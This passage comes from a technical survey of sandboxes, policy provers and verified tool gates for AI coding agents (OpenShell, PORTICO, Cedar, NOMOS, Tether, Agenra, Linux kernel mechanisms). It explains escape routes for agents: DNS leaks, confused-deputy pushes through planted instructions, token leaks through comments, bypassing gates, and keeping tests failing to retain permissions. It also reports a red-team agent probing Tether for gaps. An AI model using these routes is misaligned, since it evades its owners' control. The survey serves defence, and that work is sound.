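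- **Can data leave the sandbox?** The prover looks for a route from a readable file to a channel through which a program can send data out.
- **Can the agent write even though the policy is meant to be read-only?** The prover looks for writes that become possible through a program's abilities, a credential's scope or a protocol that the proxy does not inspect.

It needs three inputs: the policy, a description of each credential, and a registry of what each program can do. The registry might record, for example, that `git` can push. In simplified form, the question about writing asks whether some program *b* and repository *r* satisfy all of these conditions:

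```
the proxy lets b reach the code host without checking the method
∧ the registry lists b as able to push
∧ the token can write to r
∧ the owners want r to be read-only
```

For the two engineers' configuration, the solver can return "sat" with *b* = `git` and *r* = `shop`. Restoring the inspection or replacing the token makes one of the conditions false. With a single program and repository, a simple loop could find the same answer. A solver is useful when the policy contains patterns, because a pattern can match an unlimited number of hosts or paths.

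A pass on whether data can leave the sandbox warrants more caution. If the prover treats GET requests as reads, it will miss data leaked through the requested URL. Data can also leak through DNS lookups, as in the `ping` attack on Claude Code, and NVIDIA warns that a wildcard host in a rule for raw connections can allow this.

OpenShell now rejects some dangerous combinations without a solver. If it manages a credential for a host, the policy must specify a protocol that the proxy can inspect, unless the owners set `allow_uninspected_credentials`. But inspection alone does not restrict requests. NVIDIA's example for Google's cloud storage specifies an inspected protocol but allows every method and path. The rule also does not apply to a token that reaches the sandbox another way, such as an administrator's token left in an environment variable.

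### When the agent asks for more access

A strict policy will sometimes block a request that the agent needs, such as the POST request for `git clone`. OpenShell has an optional feature that lets the agent propose a change to the network rules. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes how it works:

1. The proxy blocks the request and tells the agent which program, host, method and path were involved.
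2. The agent reads the current policy and submits a new rule to an address that exists only inside the sandbox.
3. The gateway, the service that manages the sandboxes, stores the proposal.
4. A developer approves or rejects it from outside the sandbox. The agent can use the reason for a rejection to draft a narrower rule.
5. OpenShell loads an approved rule into the running sandbox, and the agent tries again.

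The agent also gives a reason for the rule, but instructions that an attacker planted in a file may have influenced that reason, so the developer has to judge the rule itself. OpenShell can draft rules from its log of blocked connections. If the log contains no individual requests, the draft specifies only the host and port, the setting that made the push possible.

At first, a developer had to decide on every proposal. In a later design, the gateway runs the prover on each proposal, approves it automatically if the prover finds no problems, and otherwise holds it for a reviewer. This saves work, but it adds the prover to the trusted computing base. If the prover misses a problem, the policy can now be widened without anyone looking at the change, whereas before, the developer would still have decided on it, only without a warning.

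When the developers connected the prover to the approval process, they used it to answer four questions about what a proposed change would add. NVIDIA's current product page, *OpenShell*, describes a more general check of whether the permissions in the model, including any access that comes from attached services, stay within boundaries set by the operator. If they do not, the prover gives a specific action that exceeds the boundary.

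The June 2026 draft *feat(policy): spike policy envelope and narrowness prover* (zredlined, 2026) compares a proposed policy with a maximum policy that the security team has approved. It uses the same method that Zelkova uses for AWS policies. A solver looks for a combination of program, host, port, method and path that the proposal allows but the maximum does not. If either policy uses a feature the check does not model, the check fails.

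Suppose the maximum allows only GET requests to `shop`, and the agent asks for the POST request it needs to clone the repository. The solver returns

`program = git, host = code.example.com, port = 443, method = POST, path = /acme/shop.git/git-upload-pack`

A reviewer who knows Git can see that this is harmless. But if the agent had asked to send POST requests to any path under `/acme/shop.git/`, the solver could have returned the same example, even though that rule would also allow pushing. A counterexample shows only one of the actions that exceed the boundary, so the reviewer has to read the whole rule before approving it.

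If the prover compares each proposal only with the current policy, one careless approval adds the new access to the baseline for every later comparison. Comparing proposals with a fixed maximum policy avoids this. The draft supports both comparisons and also scores how much access a proposal adds to the current policy.

### Credentials that the agent can use but not see

OpenShell can keep the real token outside the agent's environment and give the agent a placeholder. The agent puts the placeholder in its request. The proxy replaces it with the token if the request passes the network rules and goes to a host, port and path that the owners have approved for the credential. If the agent sends the placeholder to another host, the proxy refuses the request. Docker Sandboxes, a similar product for coding agents, also uses a proxy to add credentials to requests.

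This protects the token from theft. If hidden instructions make the agent print its environment variables or send them to an attacker, the attacker gets only the placeholder, which is useless outside the sandbox. The owners can also replace or revoke the real credential while the agent is running.

An agent can misuse a token's authority even when a proxy holds the token and adds it to permitted requests. If the network rules allow a push and the token can write, an attacker can trick the agent into pushing malicious code, and the proxy will add the token as usual. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when someone without its authority gets it to use that authority on their behalf. The owners still need to limit both the token's scope and the requests that may use it.

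Replacing placeholders with real credentials can create a leak. Some services expect credentials in the body of a request, and OpenShell has an option to replace placeholders there as well. If the owners turn this option on for a code host where the agent may post comments, the agent could write the placeholder in a comment, the proxy could replace it with the real token, and the agent could then read the token in the posted comment. The option is off by default, and NVIDIA recommends it only for services that require it. When it is off, the proxy blocks requests with placeholders in their bodies.

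### Permissions that outlast their task

An agent may need a permission for only a few minutes. But when an operator approves a new host in OpenShell, the permission stays in the policy, even after a restart, until someone removes it or destroys the sandbox. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this problem and proposes PORTICO, a tool that grants temporary permissions and takes them back.

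PORTICO sits between the model and its tools. Before the task starts, someone writes a contract that lists the agent's initial permissions, the extra permissions it may request, and the events that end them. In one example, the agent has to pass a timeout setting from `src/api.py` to `src/serialization.py`:

1. At first, the agent can use only the API file, its test file and the command that runs the tests.
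2. It asks for access to the serialization file. The contract allows this, so PORTICO issues handles, one for each kind of access to a file. A handle works much like a capability on seL4.
3. The agent uses the handles to read and edit the file.
4. The tests pass. PORTICO cancels the handles and removes them from the list of actions offered to the model.
5. The agent tries to use an old handle, and PORTICO refuses before anything happens.

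The model may still have the file's name, but that gives it no access. It cannot extend a permission by claiming that the work is unfinished, because PORTICO accepts events only from trusted sources, such as a test run that PORTICO started itself. In this example, however, the agent is allowed to edit the API test, so it could perhaps keep the test failing to retain the permission until another event ends it, such as the end of the current phase of work.

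Santos-Grueiro argues by induction that no cancelled permission remains usable. At the start, the agent has only the permissions in the contract. Before each action, PORTICO processes any events that end permissions and then works out which permissions remain. The argument resembles the proof of authority confinement on seL4, but no theorem prover has checked Santos-Grueiro's argument. The argument also assumes that every action goes through PORTICO and that PORTICO correctly identifies the effects of each tool call. If several actions run at once, PORTICO has to check each action's handle again immediately before the action takes effect. Otherwise, an approved action could go ahead after its permission ends.

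Most of the experiments used the model Qwen3-Coder 30B. To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never took them back:

| | PORTICO | Without revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to reuse an expired permission that succeeded | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Forbidden writes carried out in a scripted test | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

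The difference is unsurprising, because a system that never revokes permissions lets agents reuse them. Both versions completed the tasks equally well, so revocation did not measurably reduce performance in this small test. The experiment did not measure how often agents misuse old permissions in ordinary work.

In another comparison, PORTICO's rules stayed the same but the model saw a much broader list of possible actions. Neither version carried out any forbidden action, but blocked attempts rose from 67 to 84 over four tasks with the broader list. This suggests that hiding unavailable actions reduces failed attempts, though four tasks are too few to say by how much.

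PORTICO and OpenShell could complement each other. OpenShell cannot change file permissions in a running sandbox, so it cannot give the agent access to the serialization file for only part of a task. PORTICO can grant this temporary access, but it relies on a sandbox to contain any program that bypasses PORTICO.

Removing a network rule may not end access immediately. When a new policy takes effect, OpenShell closes existing connections on which it inspects web requests, so the next request has to follow the new rules. According to NVIDIA, raw streams remain "connection-scoped", which appears to mean that an open connection keeps its old permission. If so, the owners would have to close it themselves.

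### Single-field checks in Kubernetes

Organisations that run many agents can run their sandboxes on Kubernetes, which has its own policy check. Before Kubernetes stores a new object, such as a pod (one or more containers that run together), an admission rule can reject it. For example, OpenShell can use a Kubernetes feature that turns the root user inside a container into an ordinary user on the host. The feature is off by default. An administrator could require it for every sandbox with this condition:

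`has(object.spec.hostUsers) && object.spec.hostUsers == false`

This rule checks one field of one object. Admission rules can be more complicated, but they usually check only the object in the request. The coding agent's network rule is in the OpenShell policy, and the token's permissions are recorded at the code host. An admission rule that checks only the pod can't detect that the agent is able to push, but the policy prover can if it has accurate descriptions of all three.

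A solver can verify admission rules too. CNCF TAG Security's *Formal Verification for Policy Configurations* gives the example of an operator who wants to forbid pods with the label `foo` in the namespace `bar` (a namespace is a named section of a cluster). A proof that the rule blocks these pods would not cover a pod's other settings.

### What the prover's answer depends on

People write the prover's registry by hand, and leaving out something a program can do may hide a real problem. If the entry for `git` did not mention pushing, the solver would return "unsat" for the two engineers' configuration even though the agent could still push. Programs that run other programs are harder to describe. One of NVIDIA's example policies gives `node`, which runs JavaScript, access to a code host and a package registry. Since the agent can write any JavaScript, the prover's registry should list `node`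 as able to do anything its network access permits.

The boundary check in the June draft relies less on the registry. It compares the requests that two policies allow, so it does not need information about which requests a program would normally make. The owners still have to define the boundary correctly.

OpenShell's prover can only cover what its developers have modelled. ShoreGuard, a separate tool, has a similar feature whose documentation, *policy prover*, lists four built-in questions. One is whether a program can run even though its hash, a fingerprint of the file's contents, is not on an approved list. OpenShell's original two questions did not include this. OpenShell records a program's hash when the program first connects and blocks the program if the hash later changes. If someone replaced the program before its first connection, OpenShell would record the hash of the replacement.

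The prover also assumes that the proxy and kernel enforce the policy, but some of OpenShell's default settings make this assumption false. Unless the policy sets `enforcement: enforce`, the proxy logs requests that break the policy's method and path rules but still forwards them. One of NVIDIA's example policies gives read-only access to a package registry without setting this field. Under the documented default, the proxy would therefore forward an upload to the registry, even though the policy appears to forbid it.

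The file rules have a similar weakness. OpenShell enforces them with Landlock, a Linux kernel feature that limits which files a process can access. By default, if the kernel does not support Landlock, OpenShell gives a warning and starts the agent without them. The policy for the coding agent sets `hard_requirement` instead, so OpenShell does not start the agent if it cannot apply the file rules.

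Even with strict settings, the prover and the proxy could interpret the same rule differently. In OpenShell's rules for web addresses, a single `*` can match several levels of a path, so `/public/*` also matches `/public/archive/secret`, but in its rules for program files, `*` matches only one level. If the prover applied the program-file meaning to web addresses, it could report that the agent cannot reach `/public/archive/secret` while the proxy allows the request. OpenShell's developers could look for such differences with random tests, as AWS does for Cedar.

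Even when the rules are interpreted correctly, there are restrictions they cannot express. OpenShell can restrict which tools an agent calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to external tools, but not yet the arguments of those calls. If the policy allows a tool called `create_issue`, the agent can create an issue with any text in any repository that the tool can reach.

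## Tool permissions: verified gates between a model and its tools

OpenShell cannot yet restrict the arguments of an MCP tool call, but a policy gate can. The model proposes a typed call, which names a tool and gives a value for each of its arguments:

`create_issue(repository = "shop", title = "Download fails", body = "...")`

The gate checks the call against its rules and any state it keeps, such as a record of earlier calls. The tool runs only if the gate allows the call. Otherwise the model gets an error and can try something else.

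The owners of the coding agent need a gate whose rules are consistent and cover the written policy, whose engine applies those rules as defined, and which is the agent program's only way to reach the tools. Researchers have worked on each of these requirements, but none of the systems described here has a proof of all three.

### One call through Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AgentCore is Amazon's service for running agents. Its policy feature left preview on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A component called the Gateway forwards the agent's calls to remote tools and checks them against rules written in Cedar. A simplified rule for the coding agent might read:

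```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"create_issue",
  resource
)
when { context.input.repository == "shop" };
```

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes what happens to a call:

1. The agent asks which tools exist. The Gateway leaves out every tool that the rules would deny whatever the arguments, so the model never sees `delete_repository`.
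2. The model proposes `create_issue`, and the agent program sends the call to the Gateway with a signed token that identifies the user.
3. The Gateway turns the call into a Cedar request. The user comes from the token, the tool's name becomes the action, and the arguments go into `context.input`.
4. Cedar finds a matching `permit` and no matching `forbid`, so the Gateway passes the call to the tool. If the repository were `payroll`, no rule would match and the Gateway would refuse, because it denies by default.

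The model chooses the arguments but cannot alter the signed token, so a rule that depends on the user's identity should rely on the token. An argument such as `approved = true` is not evidence of approval, because the model can set it itself.

The rules apply only to calls that go through the Gateway, so an agent that holds the code host's token and can reach the host directly can bypass them. The owners also have to turn on enforcement, because AWS offers a `LOG_ONLY` mode that records decisions without acting on them.

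Administrators can describe the rules in English and let a language model draft the Cedar code. AgentCore then generates a schema from the tools' descriptions and rejects rules that refer to tools or parameters that do not exist. Next, it uses Cedar's analysis to look for rules that can never apply or always apply. AWS gives the example of a refund rule that can never apply because it requires a customer's tier to be both Gold and Platinum, where the author meant "or". Another rule permits a discount if the order quantity is at least 100 or below 100, which includes every order.

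When the administrator attaches the policies to a Gateway, the analysis covers the whole set. For example, if one rule permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers and another forbids refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers, the second rule cancels the first completely. AgentCore rejects such a set and reports the problem.

These checks compare the rules with the tools and with each other, but not with the English text. If the administrator wrote "$50" and the model drafted "$500", the rule would pass both stages.

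### Finding rules that cannot work

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured how often rules drafted by a language model are unusable. Their compiler splits a written policy into clauses and has a model translate each clause into candidate rules five times. A checking pass repairs or rejects defective candidates, and a majority vote removes those that appear in too few of the five runs.

Each rule blocks certain tools either while a condition holds or until it holds. For each domain, people prepare a fixed vocabulary of conditions and two tables. One table lists which tools can clear a condition, so that it no longer blocks a call, and the other lists which arguments a condition reads. With these tables, the checks only compare sets of names, so they need no solver or theorem prover.

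For example, a retail policy says to "authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation". The model produced a rule that blocks all tools until the user has authenticated, including the two tools that perform the authentication. Under this rule, no user could authenticate, so every tool would stay blocked. The compiler repairs the rule by removing those two tools from the blocked set.

Yu and colleagues counted such defects in policies for an airline and a shop:

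| Defect in a candidate rule | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks a tool needed to satisfy its own condition | 0 | 4 |
| Requires user confirmation for tools that only read | 5 | 0 |
| Reads an argument that the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| Has a condition that no available tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Applies to all tools and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| **Defective candidates / all candidates** | **29 / 79** | **7 / 53** |

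After repairs, merging and voting, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. A stronger model made some of the same mistakes. One of its rules would have refused every call in the airline domain because it required authentication, and that domain has no authentication tool.

A rule can pass all these checks and still be wrong. A telecom policy requires the agent to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The model turned this into a ban on payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time they make sense. To catch such errors, Yu and colleagues test the rules on recorded conversations of an agent that had no gate. In conversations where that agent had completed its task, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition would have refused none of 44 calls to the tool that reactivates a phone line, so the researchers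 kept it for that tool.

They then tested the gate on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Among calls that change something, the share that violated the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop, and the agent's task success did not fall. The violation figures cover only the policy clauses that the team had encoded in a reference checker.

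Stricter rules can also stop an agent from completing ordinary tasks. On a different benchmark, which simulates a workplace chat service, repairing one rule reduced successful attacks from 15 of 105 to none. But it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed when there was no attack, from 57.1% to 14.3%.

None of this proves that the rules are consistent or complete. The deadlock check examines one rule at a time, so it can miss two rules that each block the tool the other needs. Yu and colleagues constructed such a pair, and the gate loaded it without reporting an error. No theorem guarantees that every clause of the written policy has a corresponding rule, either. If the model omits a clause, or the vocabulary has no condition for it, the gate does not enforce it.

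### A rule that needs memory

Some policies depend on the order of calls. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, consider an agent that may read a company's inventory, `data/servers.csv`, but must not send it to an outside site. The agent may upload a harmless status report, `scratch/report.txt`. It proposes three actions:

1. upload `scratch/report.txt`
2. copy `data/servers.csv` to `scratch/report.txt`
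3. upload `scratch/report.txt`

The gate should allow the first upload and refuse the second, although the two calls are identical. A rule without memory is a function *f* from calls to decisions, so it must give *f*(call 1) = *f*(call 3) and cannot express this policy. Such a rule could forbid every upload of the report, or forbid the copy, but both are stricter than the owners want.

Cedar evaluates each request on its own (InfoQ, 2026), so it has this limitation. A Cedar rule could forbid uploads of any file with the attribute `confidential`, but the application would then have to update the attribute after every copy, and Cedar's analysis does not cover the code that does this.

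Tether, the gate that Sistla and colleagues built, keeps a label σ(*f*) for the content of each file *f*. In simplified form, two rules are enough for the example:

```
copy(s, d):    afterwards, σ(d) = σ(s)
upload(f):     allow only if σ(f) = Public
```

| Action | σ(report) before | Decision | σ(report) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over it | Public | allow | Sensitive |
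| Upload the report | Sensitive | deny | Sensitive |

If the agent tries to hide the copy by going through a temporary file, the temporary file becomes Sensitive, and so does the report when the agent copies the temporary file over it. By induction, the label follows the data through any number of copies. If the agent later copies a public template over the report, the report becomes Public again.

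AWS took another approach with Dogwood, a language introduced in August 2026 that extends Cedar with conditions about earlier events and is accepted by AgentCore. In an example from AWS, the agent may transfer money only to an account whose balance it has looked up within the past hour. A similar rule could refuse an upload if an earlier call had copied the inventory to the same file. But it would miss a copy made through a temporary file unless the rule's author added a condition for that case, and another for two temporary files. Sistla and colleagues conclude that such rules can track data only over a fixed number of steps. Dogwood is better suited to required approvals and running totals, which Tether does not yet support.

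The agent could also read the inventory and type its contents into a new file. Tether therefore keeps a label for the model's context, which rises to the level of whatever the model reads and never falls. The fuller upload rule checks this label too, so once the agent has read the inventory for a local check, it can upload even the harmless report only to approved hosts. This is safe, but it blocks uploads that the owners wanted to permit.

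### Proofs about the engine

Sistla and colleagues defined Tether's policy language in the theorem prover Lean, and the same definition runs as the gate. AWS, by contrast, relies on random tests to compare Cedar's Rust code with its Lean model. Among other things, the team proved that:

- adding a rule that allows a call cannot override an existing rule that denies it;
- if a policy requires another policy, nothing can override the required policy's denials;
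- the order of the rules does not matter;
- a refused action leaves the labels unchanged.

They also proved seven properties of one 24-rule policy, for action sequences of any length. One property is that data labelled Secret at the start never reaches a host outside the local network. Another is that the agent cannot gain administrator privileges after it has read sensitive or untrusted data. Proving such a property means showing that every allowed action preserves it, as in the proof of authority confinement on seL4. A language model wrote the proofs, and Lean checked them.

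Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, studied permissions that an agent uses up, such as permission to send one email. Their gate has a core, written and partly verified in Lean, that deducts each attempt from the quota before the tool runs. Failed attempts count too, because the email may have gone out even though the tool reported an error.

With such permissions, allowing more can break a task that used to work. Suppose the agent may delete files A and B once each, and the gate uses the first permission in the list that fits:

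| | Original list | Revised list |
|---|---|---|
| **First permission** | delete B, once | delete A or B, once |
| **Second permission** | delete A, once | delete A, once |
| **Delete A, then B** | allowed | B refused |
| **Delete A twice** | second refused | allowed |

Under the revised list, deleting A uses up the first permission, which leaves none for B. The revision therefore blocks a legitimate task and also allows a forbidden one.

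Agenra checks revisions with a simulation, a relation between the remaining quotas under the old and new lists. This relation must hold for the initial quotas. Whenever it holds and the old list's quotas cover a call, the new list's quotas must cover it too, and the relation must still hold after the call. By induction, every sequence of calls that worked before the revision still works after it.

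The team wrote 51 revisions to test this. Agenra certified all 21 that preserve the old tasks and none of the other 30. A certified revision can still be unsafe. For example, raising an email quota from one to two preserves every old task but also allows a second email.

### The agent program around the gate

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verified part of PocketFlow, a very small agent framework. Its main loop receives an action from the model and passes it to the right piece of code. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the loop allows reads only inside a workspace folder, calls only tools on a list, and stops after a fixed number of steps.

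The proof makes no assumption about the model's behaviour. In the Dafny code, the model is a method with no body that returns a value of type `Action`. The proof must therefore hold for every possible value, including any that a hostile model might choose.

The main argument is a forward simulation between two state machines. The abstract machine *M* describes the permitted behaviour, and the more detailed machine *I* describes how the loop works. Moon and Varshney define a relation between their states and prove that:

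1. the initial states of *M* and *I* are related;
2. if their states are related and *I* takes a step in response to an action, *M* can take a matching step in response to the same action, and the new states are also related;
3. if the step of *M* obeys the policy, so does the matching step of *I*.

They also prove that *M* obeys the policy for every sequence of actions, so by induction *I* does too. If the model sends a request to read `/etc/passwd`, for example, both machines reject the action and produce an event with no external effect. Dafny then translates the verified code into Python. The team tested the Python code with permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events.

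However, the theorem assumes, rather than proves, that the agent program cannot bypass the gate. Moon and Varshney call this assumption effect exclusivity, meaning that every external effect available to the agent passes through the verified loop. If another part of the program opens a network connection directly, the theorem does not apply to it. The owners need a sandbox to close such routes, for example by allowing the coding agent to connect only to the gate and keeping the code host's token outside the agent's reach.

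The four systems make different assumptions:

| | About the tools | About the arguments | About the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NOMOS** | The tables list correctly which tools can clear each condition | Each condition reads the right arguments and means what the clause means | Only tool results and the user's messages change it |
| **Agenra** | Tools have only their declared effects | Python code passes the real values to the Lean core | The gate handles one call at a time |
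| **Tether** | Tracing reveals every relevant effect | The inferred actions include everything the command did | The initial labels are correct |
| **PocketFlow proof** | All external effects pass through the loop | The program turns the model's output into a valid `Action` | The model of the loop leaves out concurrency and timing |

### Typed tools and shell commands

A coding agent usually has a tool that runs shell commands. Its only argument is a string:

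`run(command = "python3 build.py")`

The string does not show whether `build.py` compiles the project or uploads every file in `/work`. With a typed tool such as `upload(file, host)`, the gate can check which file would go to which host. Moon and Varshney warn that a general shell tool reduces their guarantee to whatever that tool allows. If `run` is on PocketFlow's list, the theorem is still true, but it shows only that the agent may call `run`.

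One solution is to replace the shell with a more limited runtime. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes one that runs scripts in Rhai, a small language with no built-in access to the system. Scripts can reach the machine only through operations the runtime provides, and Cedar authorises each one. This makes every effect a typed call again, but the agent can't run a compiler or `git` unless the runtime offers an operation for it.

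Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, proposes analysing scripts before they run, to find every effect they could have. Sistla and colleagues consider this difficult for shell commands, whose effects may depend on variables or on other programs. Tether instead runs each command on trial:

1. It starts the command on a temporary layer over the file system, so the real files do not change.
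2. It records the command's system calls and holds its network requests at a local proxy.
3. It translates what it has recorded into actions such as `copy` and `upload`.
4. It checks these actions against the policy. If the policy allows them all, Tether makes the file changes permanent. Otherwise it discards them. The proxy forwards or drops each network request in the same way.

System calls do not show how a program uses the data it reads. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. This avoids missed leaks but causes false alarms. For example, searching the whole disk with `grep` opens secret files, so Tether treats the agent as having read them.

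On recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). With its default settings, Auto Mode, a language-model monitor for Claude Code, caught 91.6% of the attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. The comparison includes only runs in which Tether could trace every action, so it leaves out those with background processes or databases. The team had also refined Tether's policy on runs from the benchmarks, so Tether might do worse on new tasks.

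The Lean proofs start from the inferred actions, and no proof shows that the inference is correct. If the inference missed a copy, a sensitive file would be left labelled Public. Sistla and colleagues tested the inference with randomly generated chains of file operations and with an AI agent that tried to get past Tether. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as the team fixed the gaps it found, such as a failure to track hard links (second names for the same file).

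### From written policy to formal rules

Every proof about a gate takes the formal rules as given, so an error in translating the written policy into those rules can make the proof irrelevant. As the telecom rule shows, a language model can reverse the meaning of a sentence and still produce valid code. Early versions of NOMOS also confused what a policy permits with what it forbids. Yu and colleagues prevented this by letting the model write only rules of the form "block when" followed by a condition from the vocabulary. Majority voting removes some random errors, but not a mistake the model makes every time.

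Counterexamples help people notice what a rule does. AWS describes a rule that permits discounts on large orders except for limited-edition products. A developer narrows the exception to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount that the old rule denied, even though the added condition makes the rule look stricter. Cedar's analysis shows that the new version is more permissive, and the developer has to decide whether they intended that.

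A verification tool can only look for counterexamples to properties that somebody has stated. In one of Agenra's test cases, the agent should remove the private fields from a report and email the result to Alice. The gate correctly enforced every version of the policy, but the original version required only that the email's contents be public, so the agent could send her unrelated public text. Shivakumar and colleagues then added a rule that the text must come from the function that removes private fields. An attacker's document could still pass through that function, so the policy also needed a rule about where the function's input came from.

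An empty specification is even more misleading because it is easy to prove. For example, if the formal model never writes to the log of reads, the property "every file in the log of reads is inside the workspace" is true however many files the agent reads.

Moon and Varshney had language models write PocketFlow's specification and proofs. A model with access to the code might write a specification that merely describes what the code does, including its mistakes, so they gave the step that writes the safety property only the program's interface and a template. A later step uses the code to build the formal model, but it cannot weaken the property.

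The pipeline then applies three tests. The specification must be valid Dafny. The proof must fail if the pipeline removes almost all of its content, and also if a language model inserts a plausible mistake. A proof that survived either change would show very little.

Moon and Varshney also ran the pipeline with the code visible to see whether hiding it helped. One of their two example programs was an agent that retrieves documents, and the template had no field for retrieval. When the model could see the code, it identified the mismatch and left the template's field empty. The property was then true for the same reason as in the log example. Dafny accepted the proof, and it passed all three tests. When the model could not see the code, it used the field to represent the retrieval, and the property had real content.

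This result supports the separation, but it comes from a single program. The separation may also be incomplete, because PocketFlow is public and the model could have seen its code during training. Moon and Varshney suggest, but have not yet built, a further test to check that each property applies to something that can happen.

People still have to judge whether the formal policy matches what they want. Tether's policy is hard to read because it has 24 rules and long lists of exceptions. The seven properties that Sistla and colleagues proved are easier to review. An owner can understand "Secret data never leaves the local network" and decide whether it is strict enough. But the property about protected system files exempts certain paths, so the owner also has to read the list of exemptions.

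## What a sandbox configuration means to the Linux kernel

The proofs about tool gates assume that an agent has no other route to the outside world. On most servers, the Linux kernel has to close those other routes, but it has no single setting for a sandbox. A container runtime, the program that starts containers, builds a sandbox from several kernel mechanisms that developers added at different times and for different purposes. Researchers have formal models of some of these mechanisms, but what a sandbox allows depends on how all of them combine.

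### What each mechanism decides

A program makes a system call whenever it needs something outside its own memory, such as a file or a network connection. Eight mechanisms help to decide what the coding agent's calls can achieve:

| Mechanism | What it decides | Information it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Namespaces | Which processes, network interfaces and other resources a process can name | The namespaces the process belongs to |
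| Mounts | Which files appear at which path, and whether they are writable there | The mount table of the process's namespace |
| Control groups | How much memory, processor time and so on a group of processes may use | The group's limits and current use |
| User and group IDs | Whether a process may read, write or run a file | The process's IDs and the file's owner and permissions |
| Linux capabilities | Whether a process may use one portion of the root user's privileges | The process's capability sets and its user namespace |
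| Seccomp filters | Whether a process may make a system call | The call's number and the numbers passed as arguments |
| Landlock | Whether a process may act on files below a directory or use a network port | Rules that the process or its ancestors imposed on themselves |
| SELinux or AppArmor | Whether the administrator's policy allows an access | Labels on processes and files (SELinux), or a profile that lists paths (AppArmor) |

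Namespaces limit which resources a process can name. *Towards Least Privilege Containers with CIMPLIFIER* (Rastogi, Davidson and colleagues, 2016) explains that a process cannot access a resource that has no name in its namespace. For example, the coding agent cannot stop its owner's text editor if no process number inside the sandbox refers to the editor. But a survey, *Threat Modeling and Security Analysis of Containers* (2021), cites a finding that namespaces and control groups alone do not make a container secure. A later survey, *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), reports that Linux capabilities, seccomp and policies such as SELinux's do more to prevent a program from gaining privileges.

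Linux capabilities share little with seL4 capabilities except the name. `CAP_CHOWN`, for instance, lets a process change the owner of any file. *PrivAnalyzer* (Criswell, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) explains that once a process removes such a privilege from its "permitted" set, it cannot get it back until it executes a new program. *CapAssess* points out that the exact effect of each Linux capability is hard to establish because the kernel's checks for them are scattered through its code.

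Landlock is the newest of the eight. Salaün (2026) explains in *Landlock* that any process can use it to restrict itself and its future children, and that nothing can lift the restrictions afterwards. SELinux and AppArmor need root access to set up, according to *Locking Down Science Gateways with Landlock and Seccomp* (2025), but they are more mature and work on older kernels.

### Opening one file

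Suppose the agent wants to open the existing file `/work/notes.txt` for writing. In simplified form, the kernel allows this only if

```
every seccomp filter on the process allows the call
∧ the path leads to a file through the process's own mount table
∧ that mount is writable
∧ (the file's permissions let the process's user write
   ∨ the process holds a Linux capability that overrides them)
∧ every Landlock layer on the process allows writing there
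∧ the SELinux or AppArmor policy allows it
```

The line `read_write: [/work]` in the agent's policy therefore does not make `/work` writable on its own, because any of the other conditions can still block the write. A mistake in one condition may also go unnoticed for years because another condition refuses the same requests, and then take effect as soon as somebody relaxes the other condition.

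A Landlock layer is one set of rules. Each time a process restricts itself again, it gets another layer. Within a layer, one matching rule is enough to allow an access, but all layers have to agree. The Linux kernel documentation describes the result as an intersection:

`access after = access before ∩ access allowed by the new rules`

A new Landlock layer can never widen what a process may do, so Landlock is easier to reason about than a policy that later changes can loosen.

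The kernel checks Landlock rules and ordinary file permissions when a process opens a file, but not on each later read or write. If the runtime accidentally passed an open host file to the agent, the agent could use it even if the path rules barred the agent from opening it. A complete description of the sandbox must therefore list open files as well as rules.

### A filter that never receives the path

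It might seem that a seccomp filter could enforce "write only in `/work`". The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* explains why it can't. A filter receives the number of the system call and the values of its arguments, but it cannot follow pointers. A path is text in the program's memory, and the program passes only the address of that text. If the agent puts two paths into the same piece of memory, one after the other, the filter receives this:

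```
call:    openat(AT_FDCWD, "/work/notes.txt", O_WRONLY)
filter:  number 257, arguments (-100, 0x7ffd5e10, 1)

call:    openat(AT_FDCWD, "/usr/lib/notes.txt", O_WRONLY)
filter:  number 257, arguments (-100, 0x7ffd5e10, 1)
```

The input is the same in both cases, so the decision must be the same too. The filter can allow both writes or neither.

The kernel developers chose this limit deliberately, because if a filter could read the path, another thread of the program might change the text after the check and before the kernel used it. The same problem arises with network addresses in *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a sandbox for code run by AI agents. A supervisor process outside the sandbox copies the address once, checks the copy, and then uses it to make the connection itself. For file paths, Sandlock relies on Landlock, which makes its decision inside the kernel.

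A system-call filter has to check which calling convention a program used as well as the call number, because some processors support several conventions and the same number may stand for a different call in each. The kernel documentation warns that system-call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and describes it as a way to reduce how much kernel code a program can reach.

It is also hard to tell which system calls a program needs. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (Zhan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Docker blocks only about 50 calls by default and leaves more than 250 available. If the owners record the calls an application makes in tests, they may miss some it needs later. If they analyse its code instead, the list usually includes calls it never makes.

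### The same rule with different effects

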